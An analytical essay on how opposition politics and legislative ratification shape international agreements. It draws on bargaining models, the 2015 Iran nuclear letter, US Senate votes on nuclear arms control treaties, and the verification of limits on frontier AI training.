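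Other voters consider which leader would get better terms after the election. They know that a deal at 2/3 would stay there under the dove but fall to 0 under the hawk, so signing it hurts the dove's chance of winning. If each party would otherwise have a 50 percent chance, the dove's chance falls to about 6 percent after signing at 2/3 and to about 17 percent with no deal. It stays at 50 percent after signing at 1/3, because both leaders would keep that deal. The dove therefore has a strong reason to hold out for 1/3.

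With the same figures, signing at 1/3 leaves a hawkish president's chance of reelection at 50 percent, while having no deal raises it to about 83 percent, so the hawk may turn down an agreement that would benefit both countries. Signing at 2/3 raises the chance to about 94 percent, because voters expect this president to reopen the bad deal and remove the concession. A hawk who cares mainly about office may therefore accept a worse deal than a dove would sign. Melnick and Smith think this is less plausible than a hawk who refuses to sign, and find that delay is often the foreign side's best choice anyway when an election is close.

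These swings are very large because the example assumes that voters care a great deal about the agreement. An inspection clause for data centres is unlikely to move an American election by 44 points. With smaller swings, the results would be closer to the case in which the agreement doesn't affect the vote.

### Paying to keep a friendly government in office

A foreign government may offer better terms to help the leader it prefers win re-election. Clare (2014) argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that this gives dovish leaders an advantage when their opposition is hawkish, because an adversary that concedes nothing may soon have to deal with a less conciliatory successor.

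Buisseret and Bernhardt reach a similar result in a model where a foreign government pays the home country to take part in a joint project. If the home government is friendly to the project and an election is near, the foreign government may pay more than the home government needs in order to sign. Generous terms make voters want to keep the deal, so they favour the party more likely to keep it.

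By contrast, a hostile government that wins generous terms gives voters a reason to replace it with a party that will preserve those terms. It may therefore refuse a worthwhile agreement shortly before an election. If it does sign, however, it gets a larger payment than a friendly government would.

Some evidence from International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending fits the idea that elections can help a borrower. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite Rickard and Caraway, who found that the IMF demanded milder labour-market reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. This doesn't show that the IMF was trying to help friendly governments win.

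A more extreme opposition can also make the terms worse for the foreign government. Suppose the governing party needs a payment of 1 to make the project worthwhile, the opposition needs 3, and the foreign government can afford up to 3. The current deal pays 1. In the model, a voter who needs only 0.5 still prefers the opposition, because it is more likely to force a larger payment.

The foreign government can win this voter's support for the governing party by raising the payment to 2. But if the opposition becomes more hostile and now needs 5, the same voter supports the governing party even at a payment of 1, because the voter fears that the opposition would end a project worth having. The foreign government then has less reason to pay for the incumbent's re-election. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that greater hostility can lower the offer in this way when the opposition is already electorally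 weak and the deal could affect the election result. If the opposition is competitive, greater hostility raises the offer, as Schelling's argument would suggest.

Buisseret and Bernhardt disagree with Melnick and Smith about elections that the agreement does not affect. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, beliefs about who will win such an election make no difference to whether the governments sign or how they divide the gains. Governments in this model can adjust the payment by any amount, and any change that benefits one leaves the other worse off. The one-in-four threshold therefore depends on how Melnick and Smith set up the bargaining, and shouldn't serve as a practical rule.

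### The letter to Iran's leaders

In early 2015 the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran over limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Barack Obama did not plan to submit the result to the Senate as a treaty. On 9 March, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Tom Cotton. They wrote that they would regard a deal without congressional approval as merely an agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

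The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses* collects the arguments on both sides. Cotton said Iran's leaders needed to know that a deal would last only if Congress approved it, and that the American negotiators weren't telling them this. John McCain, who also signed the letter, conceded that it might not have been the best method but thought Iran should know that Congress had a role. Mark Kirk argued that a better deal with support from both parties was the best protection against a nuclear Iran.

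Biden, then vice president, replied that most American commitments take effect without a vote in Congress, and called the letter a false and dangerous signal that the president could not deliver on the country's promises. Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, described a personal rule of talking to the president privately during such negotiations but taking no public position for or against, which comes close to restraint as defined here.

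Seven Republicans did not sign the letter, though some of them wanted much the same outcome as those who did. Susan Collins thought senators should give advice to the president and the negotiators. Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted at least 67 votes for a law letting Congress review the deal, and thought a letter from one party would not help. Dan Coats agreed with the letter's goals and said the Senate must reject any deal whose limits expired, but he wanted Democrats to join that demand.

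The *Washington Post* was also worried about the emerging terms. Its editorial said the Republicans could have mobilised bipartisan pressure for a better deal, but had instead distracted from the terms and made it easier for Obama to act alone.

### The review law and the final terms

In May 2015 the Senate passed Corker's bill, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, by 98 to 1, with only Cotton opposed. Under the act, the president must send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it, and Congress then normally has 30 days to vote on a resolution of disapproval (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026). Congress had 60 days in 2015 because the deal arrived in the summer.

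The law gave Congress a vote, but while 34 senators could have defeated a treaty, the same number could now save the agreement by upholding the president's veto of a resolution of disapproval. Any Iranian negotiator who counted votes would have seen that Obama could probably carry out a deal that most of Congress disliked. In September, 42 senators blocked a final vote on the resolution, so Obama didn't need to veto it.

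The parties concluded the agreement on 14 July. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 for ten years. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors received greater access, and other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

### Whether the letter changed anything

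Iranian diplomats confronted the Americans about the Republican senators' letter twice in Lausanne, Switzerland, on 15 and 16 March, and an American official called it a new issue in the negotiations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran confronts US about GOP senators' letter at arms talks, official says*. The official would not describe Iran's position, according to Air Force Times' *Official Iran confronts US at nuke talks over GOP letter* (2015). Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, said that a difficult process had become "a little more difficult". The main European partners also worried that the letter had given Iran leverage, according to Al-Monitor's *Europeans worry Senate letter gives Iran edge in nuclear talks* (2015).

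There is little evidence that the Republicans' letter changed the terms of the deal. A week before the letter, Obama had told Reuters that Iran would have to freeze its nuclear programme for at least ten years, and the final deal limits centrifuges for ten years. The parties announced the outline of an agreement on 2 April, less than four weeks after the letter. Iran did not accept the permanent limits that the Republicans wanted, so the letter doesn't seem to have won concessions. It may have affected smaller clauses in ways that the public record doesn't show.

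Iran's interest in support from the United Nations (UN) Security Council seems to have predated the letter. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied on the day the letter appeared and described the Council's endorsement as part of the plan. He also argued that a president who revoked the deal would violate international law. The Council endorsed the agreement six days after its conclusion.

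The letter could also have shortened the time that Iran expected the deal to last. Khamenei cited it as an official announcement that the American commitment would be void once Obama left office. But the letter was a fairly weak signal of what the next president would do, because Iran already knew that Republicans disliked the talks, and the senators had reasons to write it whether or not a Republican president would leave the deal. They wanted a vote, and Lindsey Graham said that Obama's threat to veto the review bill had changed his mind about signing the letter.

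Iran's later conduct also suggests that it didn't expect the deal to collapse immediately. By January 2016, before it received the main sanctions relief, it had removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Iran could rebuild much of this capacity if the United States left, so going first was less risky than it would have been with irreversible steps.

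The letter probably did not change the main terms or do much to change how long Iran expected them to last. The *Los Angeles Times* and *USA Today* both pointed out that Iran could now walk away and blame the Americans, but this possible drawback was never observed.

### The withdrawal and what followed

As a candidate, Trump attacked the agreement's terms and accused Iran of ignoring them. The review law required the president to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days, and in October 2017 Trump refused. Congress then had 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Republicans controlled both houses, and many of the letter's signatories were still in the Senate, but Congress did not restore them. Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and reinstated American sanctions, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

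The senators were right about what a president could do. Approval by Congress might have made leaving politically harder, because more Republicans would have shared responsibility for the deal. But it might not have prevented a withdrawal, since presidents have also left treaties.

In Melnick and Smith's example, a hawkish government that inherits a deal it dislikes gets better terms by threatening to leave. Trump used this threat successfully with Canada and Mexico, which agreed in 2018 to replace the North American Free Trade Agreement. Iran refused the further concessions he wanted, and from 2019 it gradually exceeded the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below the level used in weapons.

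The model has no outcome like this because it assumes the foreign side prefers any agreement to none. For Iran, a deal without sanctions relief may have been worth little. Iran could also wait for the 2020 election, whereas the model ends after one election. Biden tried to revive the deal, but in 2021 Iran elected Ebrahim Raisi, who demanded more sanctions relief.

Countries still disagree about the legal consequences. European governments used the agreement's procedure to restore UN sanctions in September 2025. A year later, countries disputed whether the sanctions were in force, and the United States was seeking a new international body to monitor them, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

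The 2018 exit also affected what Iran later asked for. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and an American–Iranian memorandum in June declared an end to the fighting. Iran wanted the Security Council to endorse any final nuclear agreement, and Iran's spokesman said the country would learn from experience, according to Mint's *US-Iran peace deal*. Endorsement might not help, since the United States left the earlier agreement even though the Council had endorsed it in 2015. The memorandum left the nuclear programme for later talks, and renewed fighting was eroding the memorandum by mid-July, according to Reuters' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026).

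By November, Iran was demanding that the United States lift its naval blockade, release frozen assets and restore Iran's oil sales before substantive talks began. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reports that Iranian leaders increased their demands after election setbacks for Trump's party and for Israel's prime minister. A government that saw one American president abandon another's deal in 2018 has good reason to ask for benefits in advance. But a country under blockade would probably want them anyway, so the war makes it hard to tell how much of this demand comes from that experience.

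### Criticising terms and refusing to honour them

An opposition can criticize a draft without saying that it would leave the agreement. The difference matters because, in the table from Melnick and Smith's model, China has a reason to settle for 1/3 if the hawk is likely enough to win and would keep a deal at 1/3 but abandon one at 2/3.

Now suppose that the hawk would leave any agreement, and that no new one would follow. China then gets −36 if the hawk wins, whatever it signed earlier. It gets more from the deal at 2/3 than from the deal at 1/3, both before the election and afterwards if the dove wins. China therefore demands 2/3 however likely the hawk is to win. An opposition that would leave even a good agreement gives China no reason to offer one. If China also had to give something up at the start, such as access to its data centres, it might not sign at all.

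The 2015 letter fell between these positions. The senators objected to how Obama planned to approve the deal, and Congress could in principle have approved it. But Cotton also said that Congress would approve only complete nuclear disarmament, a condition Iran was very unlikely to accept. Coats's demand for permanent limits was also hard to meet, but negotiators could at least tell from it which clause to change.

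Critics can also promise to honour terms they dislike. In June 2026 the Democratic senator Chris Murphy said that the reported memorandum with Iran amounted to surrender, but that he would support it to end the war. Such a promise makes an agreement look more likely to last, but the foreign side also learns that it can win that senator's support without improving its offer. An opposition that wants more favourable terms would do better to state its conditions first and promise to keep any deal that meets them.

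Even then, the foreign government has to consider who is making the promise. Four of the senators who signed the 2015 letter, Ted Cruz, Lindsey Graham, Rand Paul and Marco Rubio, ran for president in 2016. Donald Trump, who held no office at the time of the letter, defeated all four for the Republican nomination and would not have been bound by any promise they had made.

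## How the US Senate treated nuclear arms control agreements

Between 1963 and 2010, US presidents signed 15 major arms control agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia. Most senators could not judge for themselves whether the other side would comply, so they relied on a few colleagues who knew the subject. Those colleagues often wanted something in return for their support. Senators would have the same difficulty judging compliance with an AI agreement.

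*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that doves can make the same agreements as hawks but have to concede more at home to do so. Many people instead conclude from this period that only hawks can make peace. Richard Nixon had built a career on opposing communism, so few Americans thought him naive when he went to China in 1972. According to the paper, Hubert Humphrey could have gone to China too if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but he would have had to make more concessions at home.

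### Why senators discount a dove's word

The model has three American politicians. The president and a specialist senator, called the endorser, know whether the adversary will comply with a treaty. The senator whose vote decides ratification does not. Each of them wants resources for civilian use and also a large share of whatever the two countries are competing over. A politician's score is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

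where *m* is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, *f* is the adversary's share, and *g* is the weight that the politician gives to the international competition. Hawks have a higher *g*.

Suppose both countries spend 25 percent of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty would cut both to 15 percent. The table shows how the treaty would change three politicians' scores, multiplied by 100.

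| Politician | *g* | Change if the adversary complies | Change if the adversary stays at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.64 | +10 | +2 |
| Moderate | 1 | +10 | −2.5 |
| Hawk | 1.44 | +10 | −8 |

All three gain 10 points if both countries comply, because the military balance stays the same and more resources are left for civilian use. The dove gains 2 points even if the adversary cheats, because the dove thinks the country spends too much on its military. A dovish president would therefore sign in either case, so senators learn nothing about the adversary from the signature. A hawkish president would lose 8 points if the adversary cheated, so a hawk's signature is good evidence that the adversary will comply.

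If the moderate is the deciding senator, the treaty passes only if that senator thinks the adversary is at least 20 percent likely to comply. If the senator initially puts the chance at 15 percent, the treaty passes if a hawk signs it but fails if a dove signs the same text, even when the dove knows that the adversary will comply.

Only hawks who are willing to negotiate have this advantage. A president who wants smaller cuts than the foreign government will accept gets no treaty.

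An endorsement from a hawkish senator can solve the dove's problem. A hawkish senator who knows the facts would lose 8 points from a broken treaty and so has no reason to vouch for one. Kreps and colleagues cite research showing that members of the armed services committees are more hawkish than other legislators, so a suitable endorser is usually available. That senator can also seek concessions in return for the endorsement.

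Suppose the endorser belongs to the other party and would gain 12 points from seeing the president defeated. If the adversary will comply, the endorser gains 10 points from the treaty but gives up the 12, so a side payment worth 2 is enough to win the endorsement. If the adversary will cheat, the endorser loses 8 points from the treaty and also gives up the 12, so the payment must be worth 20. A dovish president gains only 2 points from a treaty that the adversary breaks, and so would not offer 20. Other senators who see the endorser settle for a small payment can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe, even though they know the president bought the endorsement.

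This works only if the other senators can see the payment. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the endorsement took a small payment or a large one. The payment is usually extra military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover, because a new bridge in the endorser's state would make it harder to argue that the treaty was good for national security. Kreps and colleagues call the dove's payment the ratification premium.

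Partisan hostility, like hawkishness, raises the chance of compliance a senator needs before voting yes. In the table, a hawk with no partisan motive needs a 44 percent chance, and so does a moderate who would gain 3 points from the president's defeat. Kreps and colleagues conclude that as the parties move further apart, treaties become harder for Democratic presidents to get ratified, which gives them more reason to use executive agreements. Because hawkishness and partisanship have the same effect, the theory is also hard to test. Extra resistance to a Democrat fits it equally well whether senators distrust a dove or simply dislike the other party.

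The model treats the foreign government's concession as fixed. It therefore explains what presidents give senators, but it cannot test the Schelling conjecture, which is about the concessions presidents get from foreign governments.

### The votes

The Senate approved all nine of the agreements that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. Kreps and colleagues find no statistically significant difference between these rates, and two failures are too few to conclude much from. The Senate also took more than a decade to vote on two of the Republican agreements. Nixon signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1974 and Gerald Ford signed another in 1976, but the Senate did not vote on them until 1990, when it approved each 98–0.

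The more useful comparison is between agreements with similar terms.

| Agreement | President who signed | Senate vote | What the president conceded at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 on each of two agreements | Weapons programmes that he wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | None | Defence growth of about 4 percent a year instead of 3 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | Two conditions and eight declarations |
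| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

Kreps and colleagues' article gives the New START vote as both 71–24 and 71–26, and the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) confirms 71–26. The article's table has the Moscow Treaty passing 94–0 in 2002, but the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) has 95–0 on 6 March 2003.

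### SALT I and the attempt to quiet the hawks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side.

On 20 May, six days before the agreements were signed in Moscow, Nixon asked an aide, Alexander Haig, to approach senators and opinion makers on the right and "try to mute their criticism". Haig was to tell them that the Soviets weren't deceiving the president and that the military fully supported the agreements.

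These arguments were meant to win votes at home. The administration had heard in January that no more than 20 senators would oppose the treaty, so Nixon already expected it to pass, but he wanted an overwhelming majority. Less than a week of talks remained, so quieter critics could have done little to change what Soviet negotiators offered. SALT I is therefore an example of a president asking for restraint, but it provides almost no evidence that restraint improves the terms.

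Nixon did make concessions to the military. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, demanded new weapons at the last minute, the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. Haig observed that the Republican right would cause some difficulty but had no alternative to supporting Nixon. A Democratic president could not have relied on the right in this way.

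### The Jackson amendment and the next agreement

The interim agreement let the Soviet Union have 2,360 missiles and the United States 1,710. The Americans had compensating advantages, including many more long-range bombers and a lead in missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. But Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, disliked the unequal totals. He proposed amending the resolution approving the agreement to request that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The White House supported the amendment, and Jackson accepted Nixon's promise to fix the inequality in the next agreement.

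Congress passed the amendment before talks on SALT II began, so American negotiators could use it as a public condition from the start. Ford raised its substance when he met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vladivostok in November 1974. According to the American notes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford told Brezhnev that an agreement had to rest on equivalence and that anything else would be "politically impossible in the United States". He said he needed another 200 missiles on the American side, for a total of 2,400 for each country, to win the support of Congress and the public. Brezhnev and his foreign minister complained that the American position had stiffened, but later in the session Brezhnev suggested 2,400 for each side.

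This looks like a clear success for the Schelling conjecture, and other evidence supports it. In his memoir, quoted by the Ford Library, Ford recalls that the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs urged him to insist on equal numbers but did not expect the Soviets to agree. They evidently saw equality as a real concession. By Ford's account, equality required the Soviet Union to remove about 300 launchers. The Soviets also dropped their demand to count American aircraft and nuclear weapons based in Europe.

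The Senate was probably not the only reason the two sides agreed on equal numbers. Ford told Brezhnev that an earlier Soviet proposal already fitted the pattern of equivalence, so they were close before the meeting. The Joint Chiefs also wanted equal numbers, for their own reasons. Ford said that he had postponed decisions on the defence budget and would have to decide differently if the talks failed, which gave Brezhnev a separate reason to settle. The new total also covered bombers, in which the Americans led, as well as missiles, so some of the change since 1972 came from counting more kinds of weapons.

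The value of the extra launchers is also doubtful. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told Brezhnev that 120 of the additional American missiles would be inferior and unable to hit the Soviet Union. He said the United States had to show equal totals "for internal reasons". Before the meeting, American officials had considered an alternative in which the Soviets would have more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. Equality ruled this out, and each side could now have 1,320 such missiles. The Soviet Union had not yet deployed any, so the new limit gave it room to catch up. The Jackson amendment seems to have won equal launcher totals, which senators were watching, while the United States gave up a possible advantage in missiles with multiple warheads, which may have mattered more.

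On the train to the Vladivostok meeting, Ford used the opposition in another way, as an argument for reaching an agreement in 1975. According to the Ford Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974), he told Brezhnev that he planned to run in 1976 and feared that a different president might undercut the policy of better relations. He said that Senator Jackson and others had the right to disagree, but that an agreement in 1975 would improve the chances of continuing the policy until 1980. Brezhnev told Ford that some members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, also doubted the policy, and that he would be in trouble at home if he conceded too much.

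Another of Jackson's conditions failed in the same months. The Jackson–Vanik amendment made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, particularly for Soviet Jews. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the period, Kissinger and Jackson reached an informal agreement on it in October 1974, but the Soviets rejected its terms in January 1975. Brezhnev had complained to Ford that Congress was claiming a right to judge Soviet emigration policy. The Soviet leadership probably found it easier to accept equal numbers of launchers than to let a foreign legislature supervise how it treated its own citizens.

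### SALT II

Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty set equal totals, as Jackson had requested in his 1972 amendment, but he compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. It still left the Soviet Union with larger missiles, and Jackson had never promised to support a treaty that met his condition. A foreign government therefore can't be sure that a concession made to satisfy a senator will win that senator's vote.

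Carter had a reputation as a dove. He had called for eliminating all nuclear weapons in his inaugural address and had cancelled the B-1 bomber without asking for anything in return. After the 1978 elections, a White House official calculated that the administration had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

The administration first tried to win Jackson's support by appointing one of his protégés to represent the Joint Chiefs on the delegation, but the man resigned just before the signing. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, seemed a better prospect, but he was preparing to run for president. White House aides predicted that he would look for a way to support the treaty while demanding "a huge and well-publicized price" from the administration. Baker came out against the treaty nine days after the signing.

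That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but he mainly wanted a larger defence budget. In August he and two colleagues asked Carter for real growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted through the autumn, partly because three other senators had warned him not to offset the treaty by building weapons it did not cover. On 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 percent. Nunn was still not satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter that America's military position was slipping.

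The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in the second half of August. A dispute about a Soviet brigade in Cuba caused some of the delay, but Carter and Nunn were also still bargaining in December.

Kreps and colleagues argue that Carter came close to winning ratification through concessions, which would mean that a dove was not bound to fail. This seems plausible, though Nunn does not fit their model perfectly. In the model, the endorser who demands large concessions is more hawkish than the deciding senator, but Nunn was slightly to the left of that senator on the measure of ideology they use. The measure covers all kinds of issues, so it may understate how hawkish he was on defence.

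Nunn obtained nothing from Moscow. Carter later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of higher defence spending. Kreps and colleagues find no sign that the Soviets objected to the increase. Opponents who judge success by the defence budget could count this as a victory, but it did not improve the treaty's terms.

### The Moscow Treaty and New START

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. It had no verification system and relied on inspections under the older START I treaty. John Kerry, a Democrat, said it was as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered.

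Democrats controlled the Senate when Bush signed the treaty and could have refused to approve it without better verification, but they preferred a modest treaty to none. By the time of the vote, in March 2003, they were in the minority. The Senate rejected a verification amendment from Kerry by 50 votes to 45, and another that would have required Senate approval before a president could leave the treaty by 50 to 44. Arms Control Today's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* reports that Joe Biden helped defeat the amendments because the White House had agreed to support two conditions and eight declarations added by his committee. These required the president, among other things, to report on how the United States was carrying out the treaty, but they required nothing more of Russia.

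George W. Bush's reputation as a hawk made the Moscow Treaty easy to ratify, but it also left the treaty with weaker verification. The treaty relied on START I inspections, which ended in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty was due to expire.

Barack Obama signed New START in April 2010, which set a limit of 1,550 warheads and created a new inspection system. By some estimates, New START made smaller cuts than the Moscow Treaty because it counted each bomber as a single warhead. The administration expected an easy vote, but it needed at least nine Republican votes, and most Republicans opposed the treaty. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively, an example of the distrust of doves that the model describes.

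Senate Republicans looked to Jon Kyl for guidance on New START because he had led the successful campaign against the test ban treaty in 1999. When Obama sent New START to the Senate, he promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation to win Kyl's support. Republicans gained six Senate seats in November 2010, and Obama increased the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl then said he didn't think the Senate could finish work on the treaty before the new Congress met. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that getting New START approved would now take more concessions.

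Kyl voted against the treaty, but Obama kept the modernisation plan and won Bob Corker's endorsement instead. Former Republican secretaries of state also publicly supported the treaty. It passed on 22 December with 71 of 97 votes, six more than it needed. All 58 Democrats, including two independents who caucused with them, and 13 Republicans voted for it, according to Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010).

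Kyl's conduct shows a weakness in using military spending to win endorsements. The spending benefits all hawkish senators, whether or not they endorse the treaty, so once the president has promised it to win other votes, a hawk can get the new programmes and still vote no. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the treaty and the spending pass or fail together.

The Senate's resolution made parts of the bargain binding on the president. Obama had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American bombers, missiles and submarines, and that he would seek full funding for two weapons facilities. He also had to tell Russia that American missile defence would continue, and to seek talks on shorter-range nuclear weapons within a year. None of these conditions required anything of Russia. On 20 December Democrats defeated three amendments that they said would have killed the treaty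 by requiring further negotiation with Moscow. Kyl asked whether the Senate was "just to be a rubber stamp", the broadcaster RFE/RL (2010) reported.

The contrast between Bush and Obama fits the ratification premium, but other differences could explain some of it. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, the new inspection system gave senators more to examine, and the parties were further apart than in 2003.

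Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported it, along with only 7 percent of Republicans. The treaty fell almost 20 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed, so a single endorser who brought along a few colleagues could not have saved it.

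### Demands before and after the signature

Congress adopted Jackson's amendment before the terms of SALT II were settled, so American negotiators could use it as an argument in Vladivostok. Nunn and the critics of New START made their main demands after the president had signed. Getting better terms from Moscow would then have required reopening the text, so only the president could easily offer them concessions.

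This is a serious problem for the advice to stay silent until there is a text. An opposition that waits can still bargain, but mostly over budgets, reports and promises at home. If it wants the foreign government to do more, it has to make its demands, publicly or privately, while the terms are still being negotiated.

Bargaining at home can also weaken an agreement's effect. Kreps and colleagues point out that a dove who signs deep cuts may end up with more total military effort than a moderate dove would, because the side payments add weapons the treaty leaves out. In an AI agreement, the equivalent might be extra money for military systems that a cap on commercial training does not cover. The Soviets seem to have tolerated such payments, but China might not, especially if weak checks on AI development left it unsure what the money was for.

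### The Senate Arms Control Observer Group

In January 1985 the Senate created a group of ten senators, five from each party, so that its members could influence arms control talks before an agreement was signed without fighting over them in public. The Senate unanimously approved the resolution by the Republican leader, Bob Dole, and the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, who then appointed the group. It included conservatives such as Barry Goldwater and liberals such as Edward Kennedy, and Nunn was co-chairman.

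The senators were to take turns joining the official American delegation as observers. In *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (Office of Senator Bob Dole, 1985), Byrd said that the Senate would benefit from regular access to the negotiating sessions, and that senators' informal reactions would help the negotiators "before final decisions on specific issues are made". Nunn's and Kyl's demands came after that stage, too late to affect the terms.

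The announcement left the details for the group's leaders to work out with the administration and included no request for the observers to keep quiet. Members could give advice in private. They could not lawfully reveal classified negotiating positions, but they remained free to criticise the talks and vote against the result.

In October 1985, the Republican senator Steve Symms wrote to President Ronald Reagan that no new arms control treaty could win two thirds of the Senate until the Soviets reversed their violations of earlier ones (Symms, *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, 1985).

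The group's main test was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. According to a negotiator's account in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), the delegation kept in touch with a core group of senators throughout the talks to make ratification easier. Most of Congress took little interest until the final stage, because the talks seemed to be going nowhere. The Senate approved the treaty 93–5, and Annenberg Classroom credits the easy approval to the link the observers provided between the negotiators and the Senate.

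The observers probably had little effect on the main terms. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, more than three years before the group existed. The observers may have influenced details such as inspections, but there is no clear evidence that their advice led to a Soviet concession. The treaty would probably have won a large Senate majority without them, because Reagan was a hawk, the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified that verification was adequate.

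After the INF Treaty was signed, the Senate got Moscow to clarify its terms. In May 1988 Senate leaders delayed the vote over disputed language in the treaty, and American and Soviet officials met in Geneva to settle it. John Warner, a senior Republican, said that the Soviets had responded to every request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Gets Report on Disputed Language in INF Pact*. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reported that Nunn had earlier invited the Soviet government to speak up if it disagreed with the administration's explanation of the treaty. He and Biden wanted to settle the treaty's meaning because the Reagan administration had claimed a right to reinterpret the ABM Treaty from secret negotiating records. The senators used their power to delay a vote, which they would have had even without the Observer Group. The Soviets could answer fairly easily because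 the senators were asking what the text meant, not demanding new limits.

Consulting a senator privately does not guarantee his vote, either. Obama administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl about New START, beginning in August 2009, eight months before the signing, but he still voted against the treaty.

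## Verification and compliance in agreements on frontier AI

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so a single one found after the deadline for eliminating them would have proved a violation. AI chips are harder to police, because the same data centre can run a commercial product, an intelligence programme or a prohibited training run. Before senators vote for an AI agreement, they will want to know whether anyone would detect a Chinese violation.

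### What an agreement could limit

Many proposals limit the computation used to train one system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is much smarter than humans. Their ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP already used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify a ceiling, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

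A fixed ceiling on computation also weakens over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a run at the ceiling three years after signing could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at signing. Their draft therefore also restricts some AI research, but those restrictions would be harder to verify and probably much harder to get through Congress.

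The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI like weapons that inspectors can count and cap. This is a fair objection to using computing power as a lasting measure of danger, but a weaker one to the claim that inspectors could verify a limit on computing power, because chips and data centres are physical objects.

Governments could also limit the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues propose requiring any group of more than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

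A rule might require companies to test a powerful model's risks before deploying it widely. Inspectors would then need to confirm the test results and check that the company had released the same model it tested.

Limits on military use are the hardest to check. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but set up no inspections. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests following this agreement with an official dialogue on other military uses. Existing AI commitments mostly leave each party to verify its own compliance, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as inadequate for military systems.

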